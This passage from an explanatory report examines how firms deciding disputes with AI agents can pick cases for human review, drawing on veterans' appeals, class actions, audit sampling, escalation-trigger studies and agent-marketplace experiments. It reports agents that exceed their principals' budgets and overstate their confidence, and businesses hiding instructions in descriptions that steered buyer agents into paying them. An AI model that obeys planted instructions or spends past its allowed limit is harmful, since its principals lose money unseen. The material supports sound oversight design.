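These programmes look only for awards that should have been refusals. An official who wants to avoid corrections may therefore become stricter, since a wrongful refusal is reviewed only if the claimant appeals. The Social Security Administration once measured both kinds of mistake at the hearing stage but no longer does, according to its *Annual Data for Disability Case Review*. In the delivery example, a company that audited only the agreed verdicts that a delivery met the contract would catch mistakes that hurt the buyer but miss those that hurt the supplier.

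Appeals can still reveal problems that affect many cases. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, note that federal courts see only about 3% of Social Security judges' decisions. They argue that this is enough to spot a biased judge or a misleading instruction, because the people harmed report it. This is a good reason to study disputes as a group as well as decide each one. But disputes won't reveal a mistake that benefits everyone who knows about the case.

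### Fifteen years of reviews that changed nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides claims from veterans after the US government has refused them benefits. For nearly 15 years it picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time lawyers checked them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the decision before the Board issued it.

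Random selection made this a natural experiment. The checked and unchecked decisions otherwise differed only by chance, so any later difference beyond chance would be due to the review. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups across nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to a court or how often the court reversed the Board.

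Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review probably failed by design. It had to correct errors, but it also produced the "accuracy rate" that the Board reported to Congress, and every error the lawyers recorded lowered that rate. The Board therefore counted errors very leniently. It reported rates between 91% and 95% for more than a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). It still reported 94% in 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than the year before, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

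Stanford News also reports that when the lawyers had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure doesn't represent all decisions. If 1 in 20 decisions went to court and the court sent back three-quarters of those, it would have found fault with fewer than 4% of all decisions, which is compatible with a 94% accuracy rate. The random comparison is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who chose to appeal.

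Ho and colleagues' comparison could not detect an improvement that affected checked and unchecked decisions equally. Judges may, for example, write more carefully if any draft could go to the reviewers. However, the number of cases that courts kept sending back gives little sign of such an improvement.

One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other outside bodies by appearing accurate. A manager who reports the error rate of a company's agents to its directors would be similarly tempted to make the agents look accurate.

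The Board has since changed its process, but some of the weaknesses remained in 2023. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, could not confirm the Board's accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined. The Board had not fully analysed why its most common errors occurred. It has since begun requiring judges to state in writing whether they accept a reviewer's correction.

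The Board rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, partly because it thought the study might interfere with their independence. That concern doesn't apply to AI agents, so a company can give several of them the same file and compare their decisions. It can also test its human reviewers by mixing in deliveries it already knows to be right or wrong. If the reviewers approve most of the wrong ones, a low error rate in their reports is weak evidence that few deliveries are wrong.

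### Agreements that need a judge's approval

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of thousands of others in the same position. A settlement binds everyone in the group who has not opted out, including people who took no part in negotiating it. Rule 23(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires a judge to decide whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Clamps Down on En Masse Class Claims* (2023) notes that judges must also make sure members receive proper notice of the terms.

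Suppose a fair settlement would pay the class members $8 million and their lawyers $2 million. The lawyers instead accept $5 million for the members and $3 million for themselves. The defendant saves $2 million, the lawyers gain $1 million and the members lose $3 million. The defendant and the lawyers would both ask the judge to approve the deal, and no one in the courtroom would object. The same problem arises when a buyer's agent accepts the $1,000 service plan because its principal rewards closed deals.

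Schwartz (2026) describes this from a California judge's point of view in *Return to the cave*. Once the parties agree, nobody independently speaks for the absent members, and the judge has not seen the negotiations. In 1995 Schwartz and Jack Weinstein, a federal judge, suggested that judges could become more involved in settlement talks, appoint a guardian for the absent members, or approve a settlement only if the parties changed it.

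A judge used the last remedy in a case that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic over pirated copies of their books. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, the largest class-action settlement of 2025 according to *VIDEO* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Duane Morris. The judge's preliminary approval depended partly on changes to the notice that would tell authors about the deal (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Class members could object or opt out only if they understood what the lawyers had agreed to for them.

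This kind of review takes time that judges increasingly lack. Schwartz saw one or two class settlements a year as a law clerk in the 1990s, but as a judge with nearly a thousand cases, she sometimes received two requests for approval in a week. She proposes that AI look for missing evidence, inconsistent calculations and terms that deserve a closer look, with a judge still making every decision. She argues from experience and does not count how many bad settlements judges have caught.

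*The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) suggests nearly the opposite arrangement for disputes over which documents each side must hand over. An AI would propose a ruling on each request, and a judge would decide only the ones to which a party objected. Schwartz limits this to parties who consent and have lawyers of similar ability. The two proposals are compatible, because review by objection is reasonable when everyone affected is present and able to object. A company could apply the same test to its agents' agreements and require a human to review any deal that affects a third party.

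Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge for quick protection of a fundamental right through a procedure called the tutela. Every final tutela ruling goes to the Constitutional Court, even if nobody appealed, and the Court picks a small number to review. It may therefore find a mistake that hurt someone who had no lawyer and did not know how to appeal.

The Court receives far more rulings than its judges could read, and has begun to use software to help preselect them. Software can look for rulings that fit categories somebody has already defined, such as refusals of medical treatment. A new kind of injustice may not fit any of them, so the software could miss the cases the Court most needs to see. A company that used an AI model to pick undisputed deliveries for review would run the same risk.

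### What fifty random reviews a day would find

If the two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the false-agreement formula implies that 370 (4.2%) of the 8,740 verdicts they agree on each day are wrong. Suppose the company moves 50 of its 100 daily reviews from disputes to a random audit of these agreements. If the reviewers are always right, they will find about two errors a day on average, and none on one day in nine.

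The same 50 reviews would correct about 25 wrong outcomes a day if the company spent them on disputes, assuming that the verdict that would otherwise stand is wrong half the time. So the audit looks like a waste of time if the company counts only the errors it corrects. Its main benefit is an estimate of how many errors remain, which improves as the reviews add up:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

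Here p is the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong and n is the number of reviews. In 95 of 100 such audits, the estimate will be within this margin of the true rate.

| Length of the audit | Reviews | Errors found on average | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 2 | 5.6 percentage points |
| 7 days | 350 | 15 | 2.1 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 64 | 1.0 point |

After a typical month, the company would know that about 3.2% to 5.3% of agreed verdicts were wrong, or 280 to 460 deliveries a day. That range would rule out both the 1.2% expected if the agents' errors were independent and the 6.9% expected if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The company could not have learned this from the disputes alone, because it would not know how accurate each agent was.

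The errors may also have a common cause. If 15 of the 64 involved arrival times logged in another time zone, correcting that one fault would prevent about 87 shared errors a day. The month's audit would have corrected about 690 fewer outcomes than the same number of dispute reviews, but this correction would make up the difference in eight days. If every error had a different cause, no single correction would prevent so many.

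These figures change a great deal if the reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers who caught 80% of wrong verdicts but also overturned 5% of correct ones would report an error rate of about 8.2%, almost twice the true rate, because correct verdicts are so much more common. If they caught only 20% of wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones, they would report 0.8%. A longer audit would not remove either bias. Having a second person decide each reversal without seeing the first person's ruling would help, as would continuing to test the reviewers on cases whose correct verdicts are known.

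### Drawing cases by value

A random draw is as likely to select a $100 delivery as a $10,000 one. Suppose that 8,240 of the agreed deliveries are worth $100 each and 500 are worth $10,000 each, and that the agents are wrong about 4.2% of both. The company could draw cases at random, make each delivery's chance of selection proportional to its value, or review only the expensive ones. All three would find about two errors a day.

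| How the company draws 50 deliveries a day | Value of the wrong verdicts found each day | Margin for the share of verdicts that are wrong, after 30 days | Margin for the share of money in wrong verdicts, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely at random | $1,400 | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |
| In proportion to value | $18,200 | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Only the $10,000 deliveries | $21,200 | No estimate | No estimate |

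Sampling deliveries in proportion to their value finds 13 times as much money in wrong verdicts as sampling them at random. The company can still use the sample to estimate how often the agents are wrong, but it must adjust for each delivery's chance of selection. An error on a $100 delivery has to count 100 times as much as one on a $10,000 delivery, so a few low-value deliveries can swing the estimate.

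If the company reviewed only the expensive deliveries, it would find slightly more money but learn nothing about the other 8,240. It would miss the time-zone fault if that fault affected only small suppliers, however long the audit ran.

The US Social Security Administration allows for both aims when it samples decisions that nobody appealed. Its manual, *Own Motion Review*, provides for a random sample large enough to give valid results for each region, and a separate sample of cases with features that suggest a mistake. The company could divide its 50 daily reviews in the same way. With 25 random reviews a day, estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would take 60 days instead of 30, and the other 25 reviews could go to the most valuable deliveries.

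## Experiments on which disagreements to send to a human

If the company in the delivery example uses 50 of its 100 daily reviews for audits, it has 50 left for about 1,260 disputes. Some disputes need a person more than others, so the company has reason not to pick them at random. Researchers have tested several signals for identifying these disputes, mostly by checking whether a signal matches judgements that people had already made. Very few have sent the selected cases to people and measured whether the outcomes improved.

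### How to compute each signal

The simplest signal is a split vote. Researchers often measure it as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

entropy = −p × log<sub>2</sub>(p) − (1 − p) × log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

Here p is the share of agents that answer yes. With five agents, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 vote 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97.

Stated confidence is the number an agent gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Variation across repeated answers also needs only one agent. The company asks the agent the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in its output, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If nine of the ten answers are that a delivery was late, the score is 90%. For longer answers, a variant groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups.

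To measure how similar the agents' reasons are, a separate model turns each agent's written justification into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for a case is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of agents.

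Assessed risk is an agent's rating of how much harm could result, for example on a scale from low to critical. In the expected-value rule, it helps estimate the harm from an error, while the other four signals at best help estimate the chance of an error.

### Five perspectives on a thousand posts

*Knowing When to Escalate* compared most of these signals on 1,000 English posts from a public hate-speech data set that includes each annotator's rating. Five agents, all running on GPT-5.4-Nano, decided whether to keep or remove each post. Each agent was prompted to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

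The researchers counted a verdict as shared if at least four agents gave it, and reasons as similar if their average cosine similarity was at least 0.72. They had chosen that threshold on 200 other posts. This sorts every post into one of four states:

| State | Verdicts | Reasons | Posts | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Same | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
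| Convergent agreement | Same | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent disagreement | Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The last column is the average spread of the human annotators' ratings. The agents split 3–2 on 762 posts, so a rule that escalated every split would have sent three-quarters of the posts to a human.

The test was to flag the quarter of posts on which annotators differed most. The F1 score balances the share of flagged posts that belong to that quarter against the share of that quarter that was flagged. A perfect signal scores 1, and flagging every post scores 0.40.

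| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one agent | 0.47 |
| Ten repeated answers | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy | 0.50 |
| Ten repeated answers, grouped by meaning | 0.51 |
| Difference in reasons alone | 0.51 |
| Classifier trained on 200 posts with human ratings | 0.56 |
| Verdicts and reasons combined (the four states) | 0.59 |

The combined signal did best, although the trained classifier matched it on a measure of how well each method ranks posts (0.73 compared with 0.72). The result was similar when the researchers replaced GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or MiniMax M3. But when all five agents had the same prompt, the combined score fell to 0.50, slightly below the score for reasons alone. The advantage came from the agents' different perspectives, so a company that ran five copies of one agent would probably not get it.

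The most surprising results come from the cases where agents agreed. Annotators mostly agreed too when the agents had different reasons, but still differed widely when the agents had similar ones. One explanation is that agents built on the same model were repeating a single reading of the post, whereas agents that reached a verdict for different reasons gave it more independent support. With only 41 such posts, this could also be chance.

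### Getting more evidence or calling a human

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), bases the system's action on whether the agents' verdicts agree and whether their reasons are similar. If the agents agree for similar reasons, the system acts on their verdict. If they agree for different reasons, it acts and keeps all the explanations. If their verdicts are split and their reasons differ, it looks for more context or runs another round of discussion, because the agents may not have understood the case in the same way. If their verdicts are split but their reasons are similar, it calls a human, because the agents may accept the same description of the case but weigh values differently.

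These are defaults. Any case goes to a human if the predicted harm is high or the law requires human review, and a low-risk case can skip a costly review even if the agents disagree.

Of the 1,000 posts, the defaults would have sent 127 to a human and prompted a search for context on 635. They would also have automated the decisions on the 41 posts where agents agreed for similar reasons, despite the annotators' doubts. Wawer and Chudziak found the same ordering of the four states in an earlier sample of 600 posts from the same data set, but about 60% of the posts their method flagged there were not among those that divided annotators most. They did not test whether the routing led to better decisions.

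The distinction between facts and values is also useful in disputes about deliveries. Suppose one agent relies on a gate log that records the truck's arrival at 4:50, and the other on a driver's message that gives the time as 5:10. Camera footage might settle the dispute without a human. But if both agents accept that the truck reached the gate at 4:50 and finished unloading at 5:20, more evidence will not help, and somebody has to decide which time counts as the delivery time.

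However, embeddings may be a poor way to tell these two disputes apart. "The truck arrived at 4:50, so it was on time" and "The truck arrived at 5:10, so it was late" are almost the same sentence. An embedding model could easily score them as similar reasons, which would send a plain conflict of fact to a human. It would be safer to have each agent list the facts it relied on and compare the lists.

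Some disputes that look like conflicts of values come from badly written rules. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models classify the same texts. The models disagreed mostly about texts that also divided the three researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the people and between people and models. The researchers suggest using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review, partly so that people can improve the instructions.

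### Cases that divide people and cases that agents get wrong

A signal that predicts human disagreement well can still be bad at finding agents' mistakes. If two agents misread a time zone, anyone who checked the log would agree that they were wrong. If they rule on a borderline political insult, people will object to either decision, but nobody can prove that it was a mistake. A trigger tuned on the hate-speech posts would target cases like the insult and could miss errors like the misread time zone.

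Developers mostly optimise models to predict the majority's answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats predicting the spread of human opinion as a separate task.

The two kinds of case also need different reviewers. One person with the right record can correct a misread timestamp. A contested insult may need a panel, or someone with the authority to set policy, because a single reviewer would only replace the agents' opinion with their own.

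### Asking agents how sure they are

Asking each agent how confident it is, the obvious way to find errors, can mislead because recent models often give figures that are far too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers, but only about 82% were right. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its accuracy. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent halfway through long web searches stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded.

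Discussion can make agents' confidence a less reliable trigger for human review. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents' confidence rose by about 10 points during discussions that ended on a wrong answer and by about 6 points during those that ended on a right one. Agents finished nearly 90% confident in the wrong answers, so a company that uses confidence as a trigger should record it before the agents talk.

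Exaggerated confidence can still be useful if the agent is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, because a company that can review only 50 cases just needs to rank them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence can rank cases even though it is too high to use as a probability. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, found that for five of them confidence was not a useful guide to which answers were right. Confidence depended mainly on which model was answering. If the buyer's agent usually says 95% and the supplier's agent 80%, a company that reviews the least confident decisions will keep reviewing the supplier's.

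In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models were better calibrated than the human tester, though newer models were not always better than older ones. A company therefore has to test the agents it uses and retest them after an upgrade.

An agent also needs a rule for deciding, based on its confidence, whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a version of Chow's rule. If an error is four times as bad as a review, for example, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They tested eight models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. Each model received a case with a hint about how predictable it was, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

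With no information about costs, the models differed widely in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the hint was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so when the hint was about 91% accurate. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how cautious it would be. A company that switched between these two models could see its number of escalations change sharply even if its cases stayed the same.

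Instructions helped somewhat. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, the share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both the cost information and longer reasoning. Training on worked calculations made the Qwen model almost perfect, even on a type of case left out of the training. But without a hint about accuracy, it invented the figures and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Agents can evidently learn to calculate when to escalate, but they still need a reliable estimate of their own accuracy to do so.

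### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, get that estimate from cases that people have already judged. Their system compares two pieces of text, such as two chatbot answers, and picks the one that people would prefer. It decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ, chosen so that

P(the system agrees with the human majority, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

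Here α is the rate of disagreement with humans that the user will tolerate. The system chooses λ from a limited sample, so the guarantee can fail, with probability at most δ.

To set the threshold, the system starts with only its most confident judgements and compares them with the human ones. It then lowers the threshold in steps, calculating at each one how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, and stops before that figure exceeds α.

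Suppose a company will accept disagreement in up to 10% of cases and a 10% risk that the guarantee fails. At one threshold, the system decides 200 cases and differs from people in 12 (6%). The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the system decides 240 cases and differs from people in 18 (7.5%). The true rate could plausibly be just over 10%, so this threshold fails.

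Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score by having the model imitate several annotators. For each imitation, the model is given a few examples of preferences and then judges the new case. The score depends on how strongly these judgments agree. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy compared with asking the model directly. The system starts with a cheap model, passes a case to a stronger one if confidence is too low, and declines to judge if the strongest model's confidence is also too low.

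On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair of answers. With a target of 85% agreement, the system decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% (δ = 10%). Treating GPT-4's own probabilities as accurate met the target in only 0.1% of trials. A person would have to judge the remaining 37% of pairs, though nobody did so in the experiment. The models are all old now, but the method works with any model.

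The guarantee assumes the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A new supplier whose logs use another time zone could be a much bigger change than a switch between chatbots.

The guarantee is also an average. A system that agrees with people in 90% of the cases it decides might agree in 94% of ordinary deliveries, which make up 95% of those cases, and in only 14% of the other 5%. The guarantee covers only agreement with the human majority, which can be wrong.

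Even so, this approach has an advantage over waiting for two agents to disagree, because the calibration sample includes cases that no agent disputed. If the company drew its 50 daily audit cases from all deliveries, it would have a sample of 500 in ten days, the size Jung and colleagues used in their main tests.

Their threshold partly detects human disagreement too. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority in the cases the system decided, compared with 82% in those it declined. The gap is small, so people found many of the declined cases easy.

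### Escalating because the stakes are high

A confident agent may still have good reason to call a human. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system for medical safety questions in which AI agents play roles such as nurse, pharmacist and specialist, arranged in up to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence in that level, its reasons and whether the case should go higher. If any agent asks to escalate, the case goes to the next tier, where agents can accept it or send it back with comments. They accepted 85% of cases from the lowest tier and 70% from the middle tier. The system can also request human review.

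The system was more confident when it made those requests than when it handled cases alone. When agents were more than 90% confident, the risk level was mostly high or critical. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it makes sense because the number measures confidence in the risk assessment. An agent that is 95% sure a prescription could kill someone should call a doctor. A trigger based only on low confidence would have missed the cases the system considered most dangerous.

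However, the same models assess the risk, so a dangerous case that they rate as low-risk is not escalated. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises this concern about any system that escalates selectively, since the first judge must recognise which cases need help. It recommends random review of unflagged and agreed cases by people who cannot see the AI's verdict. The results from the tiered system fit this concern. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety most, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. A company that uses its cheapest model in the lowest tier and saves its best one for escalated cases may therefore be safer doing the reverse.

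Six doctors also assessed 20 triage scenarios. With their feedback, the system got 12 right instead of 8, and none of its correct answers became wrong. But the doctors gave feedback on all 20 scenarios, so the test measured what they can add, not whether the system had called them for the right cases. The doctors agreed moderately with one another on when human oversight was necessary, and hardly at all on how safely the system had handled a case.

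### When people rule on the selected cases

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 had people decide cases selected by a trigger, and those few were small or took place outside normal operations. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two of the authors ruled on up to 100 items where two models and the existing label did not all agree. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), two physicians re-graded the 17 cases where a patient-monitoring agent rated urgency furthest above other clinicians' ratings. Neither compared different triggers. *Knowing When to Escalate* calls for a study in which human moderators work with different triggers.

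In the largest experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) had a Google DeepMind model check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy, 50 times each. They measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. Several online workers also rated each sentence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%, so replacing the AI with the workers on every sentence would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdict for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

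That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The same figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes in the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about and about 111 in those it handed over, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person.

Accuracy also depended on what the workers saw. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations for the 280 sentences. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. With practice, they stopped benefiting even from the evidence alone. This complicates the advice from the study of simulated medical teams to give clinicians the agents' votes and arguments. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide for themselves first. A reviewer could read the gate record and make a provisional ruling before opening the agents' arguments.

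*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to the delivery example. At a company that arranges home care, GPT-5.4-nano decides whether to offer each shift to each caregiver. Wang trained a smaller model on its past decisions, and the two models disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler, who did not know which model had made which decision, reviewed all 77 and sided with the smaller model in 48 and with GPT-5.4-nano in 29.

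The scheduler also ruled on 115 cases in which the models agreed. If those rulings were correct, the accuracy figures Wang reports imply that both models were wrong in about 70 of the 803 agreed cases. The smaller model therefore made about 99 mistakes, and comparing it with GPT-5.4-nano exposed only 29 of them, a coverage of 29%. Coverage was low partly because the smaller model had learned from GPT-5.4-nano's decisions. The estimate depends on one scheduler, who may be stricter than others, and on a modest sample of agreed cases.

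When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 cases it had already answered, the model changed its answer in 27% of them, three times as often as the two models disagreed with each other. Sending the scheduler every case where the answer changed would therefore have meant far more cases to review. Nobody has checked how many of the 70 shared mistakes would have been among them.

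## Dispute procedures and incidents among deployed agents

Agents that buy and sell must find a counterparty, negotiate and decide when to stop. In tests of such agents, most kinds of bad outcome involved deals that both sides had accepted, so a rule that escalates only disagreements would not have sent any of those deals to a human reviewer.

### Deals that nobody signed off

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave an agent those instructions and $100 to spend. The agents haggled on Slack and could not consult the people they represented before closing a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

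Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In the real market and one copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

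People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

A person approving each deal would probably have missed these losses too, because $38 is a plausible price for a broken bike. The loss becomes visible only when another agent sells the same bike for more. A company could look for such losses by having a second model renegotiate a random sample of deals in simulation. Telling the agent to bargain harder might not help, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices.

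One agent made a different mistake, buying its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A quick check by the principal would have caught it. People can easily spot an error that depends on something they know and the agent does not.

The participants were volunteers trading mostly cheap items with colleagues. A purchasing manager would presumably examine a $50,000 contract more closely.

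### First offers and wrong orders

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and the businesses' agents replied with offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The value is $40, so a suitable meal at $15 scores +$25. The same meal at a restaurant with no outdoor seating has a fit of 0 and scores −$15, even though both agents completed the sale.

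GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers when the system gave them the three best-matching businesses. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

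The agents also usually took the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market, and they rarely chose the third. If a later offer is better, the customer loses money without finding out, and the slower business never learns why it lost the sale.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to mislead customers' agents by putting invented awards or hidden instructions in their business descriptions. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. An agent misled this way has no reason to dispute the purchase.

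### Spending more than the principal allowed

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller received an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer received one of five budgets, ranging from below that cost to 20% above the retail price. A negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

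Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main test, exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time overall, compared with between 2% and 3% for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

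Generous budgets caused other problems. Some sellers' agents asked how much the buyer could spend, and the buyers' agents told them. The sellers' agents raised their offers above the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted without objecting. Buyers' agents with larger budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than with tight budgets.

Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself. Stanford HAI describes the 14% as lost profit, but Zhu and colleagues report it as a fall in the average payment. If a product costs the seller 80% of its usual price, a 14% price cut removes about 70% of the profit. The comparison covers only 39 cases with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the averages.

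The table sorts the bad outcomes in these three studies by whether the agents agreed to them.

| Outcome | Did the agents agree? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Price above the buyer's limit | Yes | Comparison with the limit |
| Price above retail | Yes | Comparison with the list price |
| Sale below the seller's cost | Yes | Comparison with the cost |
| Purchase that lacks something the customer asked for | Yes | Comparison with the request |
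| Worse price from a weaker model | Yes | Another model negotiating the same deal |
| Better offer ignored because it came later | Yes | A record of the later offers |
| Haggling that never ends | No | A limit on the number of turns |

A program could block most of the first three outcomes without calling a human. A payment system that rejects anything above $500 would have stopped the iPhone purchase, whatever the agent had agreed to.

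Many of the models in the Microsoft and negotiation studies are now old, and the stronger models generally broke spending limits less often. But Project Deal suggests that people can still lose money because of a gap in bargaining skill, even when both agents are competent enough to follow their instructions.

### Two draft protocols and one for recording terms

A principal that notices a bad deal needs a way to contest it. ADP and ADRP are draft procedures for disputes between agents. Both are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF hosts but does not necessarily endorse. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is a standard for recording the terms of a deal.

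| | ADP | ADRP | LCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, expired in April 2026 | Draft, expires in March 2027 | Announced in June 2026 |
| Who can file a dispute | Agents | Principals or their delegates | Set by the parties' terms |
| What an AI decides | Whatever the parties' rules allow | Disputed transactions up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| What sends a case to a human | No fixed trigger | A value above $1,000 | The buyer's own policy, before the deal |
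| What becomes final | Set by the parties' rules | Payment if nobody objects in time, or a ruling after one appeal | Set by the parties' terms |

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (ADP; Kotecha, 2025) leaves the most to the parties, including whether a human reviews the dispute. It specifies how an agent files a claim, how the other side's agent answers and how both submit evidence. In one example, an agent claims $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond, and a panel of two AI judges and one human rules on the claim. The panel includes a human because the parties' rules require one, but other parties could agree to an all-AI panel.

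If the parties' rules permit, the service may rule by default against a side that does not answer in time. An agent that was offline for a week could therefore lose a claim its principal never heard about. Michigan's fraud system had the same weakness, since it treated a failure to respond as evidence of guilt.

The draft describes Kotecha's company, Consulate, as the first production deployment of ADP. Its sample registry lists an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but that entry illustrates the file format and is not evidence that anyone has used the system.

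Stone's draft, ADRP, lets agents flag problems but not file claims. Arbitrators see only disputes that need judgement, such as whether the work was good enough. Code can settle the others, such as whether an agent exceeded its authority or its permission had expired.

Stone illustrates this with a $250 hotel booking. The principal asks for a room in Portland without naming a state, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The agent's log proves that it made the booking, but not that the principal wanted that booking. The agent flags the problem, the principal files a claim, and a panel of AI arbitrators returns $175 to the principal and leaves the hotel $75. The principal also forfeits $12.50 of the $25 filing fee.

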